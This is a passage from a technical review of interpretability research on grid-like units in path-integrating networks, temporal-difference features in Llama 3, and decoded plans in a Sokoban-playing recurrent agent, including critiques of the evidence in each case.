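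The threshold came from shuffled maps, in which the patches of high activity kept their shape but moved to random positions. For each unit, the researchers found the score that 95% of its shuffled maps stayed below, then averaged these scores across units to get 0.37. In the trained network, 129 of the 512 linear units (25.2%) scored above 0.37, compared with about 26 (5%) expected by chance. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before. In 100 further training runs, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar form of regularisation.

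The units' maps are more hexagonal than shuffled maps, which contain scattered patches of the same shape. This comparison can't show that path integration produced the hexagons, and the result without dropout suggests that the task wasn't enough to produce them.

Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that searched for a hidden goal. A second recurrent network chose the actions and learned from reward. Its inputs included the linear layer's current activity and the goal code, which was the layer's activity when the agent last reached the goal. In the agent, 21.4% of the linear units were grid-like. However, the path-integration network continued to learn from place-cell targets, and reward never adjusted its weights, so reward could affect it only by changing where the agent went.

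The researchers used two interventions to test whether the agent used the code. In one, they replaced the goal code with activity recorded at a random location that the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. Like swapping activations in the corridor, this shows only that the agent relied on a code for location, whether or not that code was hexagonal.

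The other intervention tested the grid-like units. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code reduced the average score to 126.1 points per episode, compared with 152.5 when the researchers silenced a random quarter that excluded the strongest head-direction units. Each visit to the goal earned 10 points, so the difference was about 2.6 visits per episode. This is good evidence that the agent relied on those units, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on their hexagonal pattern, because units with high gridness scores may also contain more information about position than the average unit.

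### Eleven thousand path integrators

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying settings such as the architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss and format of the position output. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit had a gridness score above 0.8.

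Most networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one such unit. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share. Their results can't be compared directly with Banino and colleagues' 25%, which is the share of units in one network that passed a much lower threshold.

The format of the target mattered most:

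| Target that the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Simulated place cells with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) response | No more than in smoothed noise |
| Difference of Gaussians | Rare: in a dense search of the most promising settings, one run in 1,086 did better than the softmax version |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, but sensitive to the width of the response and the random seed |
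| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

In the last three rows, each simulated place cell has a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells have no such ring, vary in width and often have several fields. Networks with the more realistic targets in the last row still tracked their position accurately. The researchers also found that several earlier papers described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal peak heights, but the code used a difference of softmaxes. When they trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared.

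The grids also lacked important properties of real grid cells. Almost every network had only one grid spacing instead of several modules, and the programmer's choice of target width determined that spacing.

### Why the target determines the pattern

The explanation comes from a theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, who had trained some of the earlier networks. Let P be the table of targets, with one row for each location and one column for each simulated place cell. Suppose a single hidden unit has activity pattern g across the locations, scaled to length 1. The best linear reconstruction of P from g is ggᵀP, and its squared error is

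‖P − ggᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀPPᵀg.

The error is lowest when gᵀPPᵀg is highest, so the best g is the top eigenvector of PPᵀ, the matrix of similarities between the targets at different locations. With k hidden units whose patterns are orthogonal, the best patterns span the top k eigenvectors.

This connects the dispute to the proposal by Stachenfeld and colleagues. If the targets were the columns of the SR matrix M for a symmetric random walk, PPᵀ would be M², which has the same eigenvectors as M and the graph Laplacian. A network trained on those targets could develop Laplacian eigenvectors because its targets already contained them.

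If the similarity between two locations depends only on the distance and direction between them, and edges don't matter, the eigenvectors are waves. Each wave's eigenvalue is the square of its strength in the target's response. For a Gaussian response of width σ, the strength is proportional to exp(−k²σ²/2), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This strength is greatest at k = 0, where the pattern is constant and has no grid.

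Subtracting a wider Gaussian weakens the long waves, so the strongest one can have a finite length. Take a centre of width σ_E and a surround of width σ_I with equal total weight, which is roughly what a difference of softmaxes does. The strongest wave then has

k² = 2·ln(σ_I²/σ_E²)/(σ_I² − σ_E²).

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the wavelength is about 78 cm, and doubling both widths doubles it. Waves of this length are equally strong in every direction. According to the theory, if activations can't be negative, the best pattern is the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which forms a triangular lattice.

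This calculation does not use the agent's movement. A follow-up paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), notes that Sorscher's group had itself obtained grid-like units from simple networks that reconstruct these targets without velocity input.

### The reply and its answer

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the results of the large search were entirely consistent with their theory. In their view, hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should".

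In a 2023 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues answer several of the reply's more specific points. By their account, the reply presents difference-of-softmax targets as robust to changes in width, but its tests cover only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids often disappeared. They repeated this with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and got the same result.

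The other main disagreement is about Gaussian targets, which are easier to justify biologically. Sorscher's group released code that trained a network on these targets and produced square lattices, using 50% dropout and an architecture similar to Banino and colleagues'. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser, although the networks still tracked their position well. They also trained the simpler networks on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, and the gridness scores were no higher than those of smoothed noise.

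Both groups agree that the targets matter. The theory correctly predicts that many targets will produce no grids, but it is less successful at predicting when grids will appear. With difference-of-Gaussians targets, most networks formed no grids even at settings where the theory allows a lattice. The theory describes the best possible solution to a simplified problem, and training a recurrent network may not find that solution.

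On either account, grid-like units are a poor test of whether an agent has learned where it is. Thousands of networks tracked their position accurately without them, and where grids appeared, their spacing came from the training target. Decoding the agent's position from its internal activity, or testing whether it can take a new shortcut, is more relevant. Banino and colleagues' agent took new shortcuts when doors opened, which the comparison agents did not do reliably.

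### Spatial units in networks that never navigated

The hippocampus and nearby regions also contain head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular direction, and border cells, which fire when it is near a wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for these and for place cells in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, each with trained and with random weights.

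The researchers took pictures in 24 directions from each of 289 positions in a virtual laboratory and passed all 6,936 pictures through the networks. They applied criteria from neuroscience to every unit. For example, a border unit had to be sufficiently more active near one wall than in the centre. Many units qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most responded to a mixture of position, direction and nearness to walls. The untrained networks also contained such units.

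Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall, and tested them at positions left out of training. Even when trained on 30% of the positions, the decoders did much better than guessing, including when the network had random weights. Training VGG-16 on photographs reduced the errors further, but much of the spatial information was available without it.

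They then removed the units with the strongest spatial responses and trained new decoders on the rest. Removing even a large share of the best place units hardly changed the error in decoded position, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. The same was true for heading and distance to the wall. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights increased the error more, though the other units still carried some information.

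This shows that the information is redundant, but not that an agent could do without its place units, because the researchers trained a new decoder after each removal and it could use whatever was left. Banino and colleagues silenced units without retraining the agent, so their experiment is a better test of what an agent relies on.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* appeared in eLife with its peer reviews, and the reviewers thought its conclusions about the brain went too far. One pointed out that the paper doesn't examine grid cells. Another noted that few of the place units responded to location regardless of heading, as many real place cells do, and that decoding position from many weakly tuned units isn't surprising. The second reviewer argued that showing place units don't matter for spatial cognition would require removing them from a network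 that navigates. In their response, Luo and colleagues describe the networks as a null hypothesis rather than a model of the brain, and say they plan to test other environments and blurred images.

Even if the null hypothesis is wrong about rats, it is useful for studying artificial agents, because place-like units in an agent that navigates by sight may have existed before training.

### Why random weights preserve spatial structure

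Random networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and nearby places usually look alike. Consider a wide layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases, followed by the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If θ is the angle between two input vectors, the cosine similarity of the outputs is approximately

[sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ]/π.

This decreases steadily as θ grows, so the layer changes the similarities but keeps their order. Their rank correlation with an exact target would be the same before and after the layer.

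Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor sees landmarks A and B from cell 1, B and C from cell 2, and C and D from cell 3, and receives an on-off signal for each landmark. Neighbouring cells share one landmark, and the two end cells share none:

| Cells | Similarity of inputs | After one random layer | Similarity of SR rows (random walk, γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
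| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The untrained layer orders the pairs exactly as the SR does, although its weights contain no information about how the agent moves. Both orders reflect the layout of the corridor, which determines what the agent can see from each cell and how easily it can reach the others.

Real layers have a limited number of units, so chance differences between their weights can disturb the order, especially if the inputs are almost identical. This would fit the scores that Chua and colleagues reported for untrained networks, which were 0.24 when the agent saw only its surroundings and 0.11 when it saw the whole grid.

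The argument doesn't apply in the same way to Banino and colleagues' first network, which had no vision. A rat can move at the same speed anywhere in the arena, so its velocity at one moment contains no information about its position, and the network has to add up movements over time. The untrained network's error of 91 cm is what one would expect from useless outputs, but the output weights were random, so the hidden units may have contained more information about position than the outputs did. Smoothed noise is a more important baseline for gridness scores than the untrained network. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Sorscher's group had earlier found the hexagonal patterns in Banino and colleagues' network indistinguishable from such noise.

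Comparisons with real neurons need similar care. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which path-integrating networks predicted the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in such networks. They suggest that networks with more varied activity may predict neurons better because they give a linear regression more patterns to combine, whatever those patterns are. They measured this variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances of the activity along its principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3 if it is split equally among three. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, but the researchers caution that this correlation isn't yet strong evidence.

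Random weights are less of a problem when the agent cannot easily move between places that look alike. If a glass wall separates cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, the landmarks look the same as before, so an untrained layer still gives both pairs of neighbours a similarity of 0.61. But because the agent can no longer cross, the SR rows become (1.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the similarity is 0.6 for cells 1 and 2 and 0 for cells 2 and 3. A trained network that separates cells 2 and 3 in the same way must have learned something about movement or reward, because the agent cannot see the wall.

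## Temporal-difference quantities in a language model

The networks discussed so far learned from movement, images or reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for related quantities in Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. They described small environments in the model's prompt. Llama's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so whatever it learns about a new environment has to be in its activations. Learning from a prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

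The estimates Llama should have after ten moves depend on both the environment's rules and how Llama learns. The researchers therefore ran simple learning programs on the same experience and used the programs' changing estimates as targets.

### The temporal-difference error

Many reinforcement learning agents correct their estimates after every move by a fraction of the temporal-difference (TD) error. In Q-learning, the error after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′ is

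δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the agent then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α is a small number.

In the first task, the Two-Step Task, Llama picks left or right and sees either an apple or an orange. It then picks left or right again and receives points. Suppose a Q-learner assigns a value of 2 to going left at the start and 6 to the best action at the apple. If it goes left and sees the apple, the error at γ = 0.99 is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 3.94. With α = 0.1, the value of going left rises to 2.394 before the learner has received any points.

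Demircan and colleagues compared this learner with a "myopic" one, for which γ = 0. The first choice never earns points, so if the myopic learner's values start at 0, its value for that choice stays at 0. The episode ends after the second choice, leaving no next state to value, so the two learners make the same errors on that choice and only the first can distinguish them.

### Sparse autoencoders

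Llama has 80 blocks, and each one adds its output to a vector of 8,192 numbers per token, called the residual stream. A single entry of this vector rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder turns the vector h into feature activations z, with negative values set to zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

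‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁²,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations and β sets the strength of the penalty on them. If the decoder has the patterns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, it can build (3, 3) from the first pattern at strength 3 or from the other two at strength 3 each. The penalty favours the first solution.

The researchers trained a separate SAE for every block and every task, correlated each feature with the target, and reported the highest correlation. They call it r, which usually means a Pearson correlation, but don't name the type. A few dozen features were active in a typical block, so the search covered perhaps two thousand candidates. In the Two-Step Task, which had thousands of recorded choices, chance would not produce a correlation above 0.5 from that many candidates. But a feature could easily exceed 0.5 by tracking something else correlated with the target, such as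 the points just received.

### Three tasks and their reference learners

Llama played the Two-Step Task 100 times, for 30 episodes each, with random actions in the first seven episodes. It earned more than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The researchers measured how well several models predicted Llama's choices. Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for the myopic learner and 5,745 for a model that only repeated frequent actions.

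Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner is statistically reliable (p = 0.001) but small. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.55, and the myopic learner about 0.54. The researchers also averaged the TD error over the last four moves because this "gave a good behavioral and representational fit". They therefore adjusted the target partly to match the activations they then compared it with.

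The second task avoids this problem because the target belongs to a known agent. Fifty Q-learning agents each learned to cross a 5 × 5 gridworld, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for any other move. Llama predicted each next action from a transcript of the agents' positions, actions and rewards. Its predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as copying sequences of actions.

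The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 node names, generated by a random walk on a 15-node graph with three communities, and had to predict the next name. Every node has four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy is 25%, and Llama averaged 24.3%. The main target was a successor representation (SR) learned by the TD rule, and the alternative was a transition matrix learned by counting moves.

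| Task | Reference learner | Correlation with its TD errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Step | Q-learner chosen to fit Llama | 0.58 for the best feature |
| Gridworld | The agent that Llama was predicting | At least 0.75 for each of four features |
| Graph | TD learner of the SR | 0.60 for the best features |

The results for values were similar. In the first two tasks, features that correlated with Q-values emerged gradually over the blocks, and in the gridworld they matched the agent's Q-values better than they matched myopic values. In the graph task, the highest correlation was 0.62 with the SR and 0.49 with the transition matrix. Centred kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of activations instead of single features, was also higher for the SR.

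### Switching features off

The researchers then intervened on the features that correlated with TD errors. Before each choice in the Two-Step Task, they passed the residual stream at block 34 through the SAE, set the feature that best matched the TD error to zero, and put the reconstructed vector back. Llama then earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature in that block with the lowest correlation to the TD error did not make its behaviour less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 weakened the correlations of features in later blocks with both Q-values and TD errors.

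In the gridworld, they switched off four TD features, each in a different block from block 40 onwards. Llama became much worse at predicting the agent's actions, whereas switching off the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect. Later representations also correlated less with values and errors. This experiment is cleaner than the one in the Two-Step Task because Llama read the same transcript in every condition. In the Two-Step Task, a worse choice changes what Llama reads next, which may itself disturb its later representations.

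In the graph task, switching off one TD feature in block 64 reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, still well above the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 names. Features in later blocks matched the SR less well, and the layout of the communities was distorted in block 65. The correlation with TD errors recovered within a few blocks, so other parts of the network must have carried or recomputed much of the same information. Demircan and colleagues describe no control feature for this task.

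These results go beyond correlation because they show that Llama's behaviour depends on the features. But the control is weak, because a feature that is almost always inactive will correlate with nothing, and removing it will change nothing. A better control would be as active as the TD feature and have as large an effect on the rebuilt vector, but correlate with some other quantity.

The interventions also don't test the update rule. A TD error is supposed to change the value estimate the learner uses on its next visit. In the earlier example, suppressing the error of 3.94 once should leave the value of "left" at 2 instead of 2.394 when the learner next reaches the start. To test this, the researchers could alter the feature after a single move and measure the corresponding value an episode later. They instead altered it at every choice, which shows that later blocks depend on the feature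 but not that Llama uses it to learn.

### Other quantities that would correlate

A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply remember the most rewarding episode and repeat its actions. This "look-up" model fitted Llama's choices in the Two-Step Task worse than Q-learning did, but in the 5 × 5 gridworld it predicted actions about as well as Llama did. The researchers then used a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting cell in each episode. The look-up model's predictions stayed near chance, while Llama learned to predict the agent's actions.

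That rules out look-up, but not a strategy based on distance to the goal. The prompt gives the coordinates of every cell, so Llama could identify where the +1 reward occurred and predict moves toward it. In an open grid with these rewards, the value of a cell d moves from the goal is close to 2 − d. Any feature that tracks distance to the goal will therefore correlate strongly with Q-values, and the paper includes no comparison with distance. Distance explains the match with TD errors less naturally, but the myopic errors also had high correlations in this task, so part of the match may come from unexpected immediate rewards.

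In the graph task, a feature that detects only one word could look like part of the SR. For a node with no links outside its community, the exact SR at γ = 0.99 gives 8.6 expected visits to that node when the walk starts there, 7.6 to 7.8 when it starts elsewhere in the community, and 5.9 to 6.3 when it starts in either of the other two communities. A feature that is active only at that node has a correlation of 0.59 with the node's column of the SR, but −0.16 with its column of the transition matrix, because the walk always moves to a different node. Some of the SR's advantage over the transition matrix may therefore come from counting the current node as a visit. Subtracting the identity matrix from the SR before the comparison would test this.

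The reference SR was probably also far from the exact one. Over 400 moves, the walk visits each node about 27 times. If the learner starts with a table of zeros and makes one update per move at the stated learning rate of 0.05, the entries in each row will sum to about 1.3 by the end, compared with 100 in the exact matrix. The current node and its neighbours dominate such a table, so it contains little information about long-range predictions.

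Better evidence for long-range structure comes from a linear decoder that identified bottleneck nodes, the ones that connect communities, in runs left out of its training. Every run assigned new names to the nodes, so the decoder couldn't rely on particular words. Llama can predict the next name without information about which nodes are bottlenecks. However, this information could come from counting transitions as well as from TD learning.

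Llama could reach the best accuracy in this task with induction heads, which are attention mechanisms that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. Demircan and colleagues leave open whether induction heads also produce the TD-like features. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of explanation. It uses a similar task from *ICLR* (2025), in which language models read random walks over arbitrary words arranged as a grid or a ring. It mixes grid and ring walks and measures how much context the model needs before it follows each graph. Induction heads should gather transition counts at the same rate on both graphs, so a model that needs disproportionately more context for the denser one must be using something other than induction heads.

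The researchers repeated most of the correlational analyses on two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, with similar results. Both were worse than Llama at the Two-Step Task, yet their features correlated with TD errors and values about as strongly as Llama's did. A model can therefore have these features without using them to choose well. The replications included no interventions, and the paper has no untrained baseline for any of the three models.

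### A transformer with derived weights

Llama is a transformer, a network in which attention lets each position in the input draw on others. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proved that a simplified transformer can carry out TD learning exactly. The proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax function, and covers only estimating values under a fixed policy.

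The input is a table with one column for each observed move. A column contains the features φ of the state, the features of the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. A final column contains the state whose value the network should estimate. The derived weights change only the bottom row, which initially contains the rewards. After each layer, this row contains the TD errors for the current estimate, and its last entry is minus the estimated value. If that estimate is w·φ, each layer performs the update

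w ← w + (1/n)·C·Σ (R + γw·φ′ − w·φ)·φ,

where n is the number of observed moves, φ′ describes the next state, and C is a matrix that sets the step size.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose the agent has moved from cell 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 into the wall, where it earned 1. With an on-off feature for each cell, γ = 0.5 and C = 3I, the layers give:

| Layers completed | TD errors for the three moves | Values of cells 1, 2 and 3 |
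|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.75 |

With more layers, the values approach the exact solution of 0.5, 1 and 2.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested whether training would produce these weights. They trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in each layer, to estimate values in 4,000 random variants of a standard test environment, leaving every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 random seeds and rescaled, the trained weights closely matched the derived ones. The same architecture can implement another method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. TD learning did not emerge when either the transitions or the features were the same in every task.

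This comparison is much more specific than a correlation with a feature because the researchers know which weights implement the algorithm and where in the activations the errors should be. The evidence for why training finds these weights is weaker. For a single layer, they prove that the expected updates can't leave a certain set of weights that includes a TD solution, but they don't prove that training reaches this set.

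The result shows that TD learning in context is possible, but it doesn't identify the mechanism in Llama. The small network learned from reward, using a TD loss, whereas Llama learned from text. The timing also differs, since the derived network revises the errors for all past moves from layer to layer, while the reference learners for Llama update their estimates from move to move. If Llama worked like the derived network, its TD errors should shrink over successive blocks within a single token, which researchers could test.

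Later constructions cover more cases. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the analysis from estimating values to improving the policy, and *One for All* (2026) derives weights for non-linear attention. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a single linear layer performs one TD update per pass and appends the result to its input for the next pass, so it can perform more updates without additional layers.

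### Targets and strategies in later work

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) computes TD errors for a language model without choosing a reference learner. It divides a written solution into paragraphs and has the model continue several times from the end of each one. The average outcome is used as the value at that point, so the value estimates the model's own chance of answering correctly from there. If 4 of 10 continuations are correct before a paragraph and 7 of 10 after it, the TD error at γ = 1 is 0.3. The paper then uses a probe to test whether the activations encode this error.

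Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found that value was easy to decode from a network that apparently relied on something else. They trained the network, a three-layer transformer, to choose the best action in new 5 × 5 gridworlds after reading a record of exploration. A linear decoder accurately recovered the values of states in gridworlds left out of the decoder's training. But it did even better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves. A goal two cells across and two cells up and a goal four cells straight ahead are both four moves away, but their straight-line distances are 2.8 and 4.

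By the second layer, the direction to the goal was also decodable. Blocking that layer's attention to remembered moves near the current cell or the goal made the network's choices worse, while blocking its attention to moves in between did not. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network works out the angle to the goal and moves that way, without following a gradient of values or retrieving a path. In mazes shaped like branching trees, where straight-line direction does not help, they could decode value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. In these mazes, the network appeared to mark remembered moves on the route from the root of the tree to the reward, and to head back towards the root when it was off that route.

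## Plans inside a Sokoban agent

For Llama, researchers could compute a target by running a known learning program on the same experience. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small walled grid, the rules are fully known, but no formula gives the plan that a particular agent should have partway through a level. Researchers have therefore used the agent's later behaviour as the target. They let it finish the level, record which way it pushed the boxes, and test whether its earlier activations encoded those pushes.

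### The game and the agent

A standard level has an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. When the agent walks into a box, it pushes the box one square ahead if that square is free. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing the level, a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and a small penalty at every step.

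An SR for this game would be enormous. Without inner walls, four boxes and the agent can be arranged in 38 million ways, and every level has different walls. A search program can find the shortest solution to a level, but the agent may solve the level differently or fail, so this solution isn't a suitable target either.

The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a "tick". It is model-free, meaning it learns from reward and has no component built to predict the next board.

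DRC agents solve more levels if researchers hold them still for a few steps at the start while their networks keep computing. The improvement from these "thinking steps" suggests that the agents plan, but it could have other causes.

### Targets taken from later moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the memory of a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on. They gave every square two labels. One is the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never".

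Suppose a row of four squares contains, from left to right, the agent, a box, an empty square and a target. If the agent pushes right twice, the box labels are initially "never", "right", "right" and "never". After the first push, the label of the second square changes to "never", because no box will leave it again.

These labels resemble a simplified SR for the agent's policy. They give the direction of the next move at each square but not its timing.

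Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers at a single square, or from a 3 × 3 patch of squares. Most squares are labelled "never", so they measured macro F1. This score combines precision and recall for each of the five labels, then averages the labels equally. A probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2. Averaging the published scores for each label gives:

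| Input to the probe | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the memory, by layer | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the memory, by layer | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The raw observation is a weak baseline because each of its squares shows only what is on that square, whereas the agent's memory at the same square has received information from across the board. An untrained DRC would be a better control, since its random convolutions would also spread some of that information.

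Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 parameters, compared with 160 for a one-square probe, but they were only slightly more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation. The agent's memory therefore seems to organise future moves by place rather than by time.

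Because the probe's targets come from the agent's behaviour, its scores are harder to interpret than a match with an SR. If an agent always takes its highest-rated action, its current board and memory fully determine its future, so a powerful enough decoder could predict that future whether or not the agent planned. This explanation is less likely for a linear probe with 160 parameters, but still possible. A wrong prediction may also mean either that the probe failed or that the agent later changed its plan. Nor does the score measure how good the agent's moves are, since correctly predicting from its memory that it will jam a box into a corner counts as a success.

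### The effect of extra ticks

Bush and colleagues tested how the decoded plan develops by holding the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers. Bush and colleagues describe this as the plan improving, but the rise shows only that the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

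A set of handcrafted levels tests more directly whether the extra ticks help the agent look ahead. In each level, one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. As the corridor lengthened from 2 to 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and then 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent dropped the blocking push when the path reached the entrance. A fixed rule about nearby boxes wouldn't explain why the agent needs more thinking steps for longer corridors.

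They also describe plans growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, like a bidirectional search, but this evidence is qualitative and comes from selected levels. The agent's replanning was unreliable. The decoded plan changed in three of the five examples where a wall disappeared and opened a better route.

### Adding a different plan

The probes also provide a way to change the plan. For each label k, a probe has a vector w_k, and adding it to the memory g at a square,

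g′ = g + w_k,

makes the probe more likely to read label k there. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The success rates, in per cent with standard deviations, were:

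| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, from probes | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent, random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box, from probes | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box, random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's route. Their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the memory along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, regardless of what the vector represents. The box result in layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there.

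Another experiment is harder to explain as damage. In 200 levels with a corridor like the one above, the agent failed every time without thinking steps. Adding a vector that marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto let it solve levels it had failed. But the result depended on the layer, and in layer 2, vectors for pushing the box out of the way did no better than random ones.

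To show that an agent in the three-cell corridor relied on M, an experimenter had to change its predicted visits without changing the cell it appeared to be in. These interventions come close to that test, because the agent still sees the true board and only the predicted moves change. They should also produce a specific new route, whereas switching off a feature in Llama should mainly worsen performance. The evidence that the agent uses its predicted moves is therefore much stronger than the evidence of use for the successor features of Chua and colleagues, even though their target was exact.

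### A series of checkpoints

Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes on that agent's own behaviour and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than with none. The probes' success at decoding the agent's plans was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved. The agent benefited reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode its plans fairly well. The gain in macro F1 over the 15 extra ticks also appeared early in training, at about the same stage as this benefit.

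Any two abilities acquired during training appear to rise together if only an untrained and a fully trained agent are compared. A series of checkpoints from during training can show which ability appeared first, and so can contradict a proposed explanation. For example, if the agent had benefited from thinking steps after 5 million steps of training but its plans had become decodable only after 40 million, those plans couldn't have caused the early benefit.

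But the checkpoints come from one training run, and many things improve over a run. The probe's target, the agent's future moves, also changes. An inexperienced agent may behave erratically, which would make its moves hard to predict from any representation, so macro F1 could rise because the agent became more consistent. Scoring the raw-observation probe at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from that consistency.

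Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent for 2 billion steps and measured the benefit of thinking steps throughout training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. After about 200 million, it levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Yet the agent's success on medium levels without thinking steps kept rising, from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end, so a smaller benefit needn't mean less planning. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to decide for itself when to take extra time.

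### The second agent on hard levels

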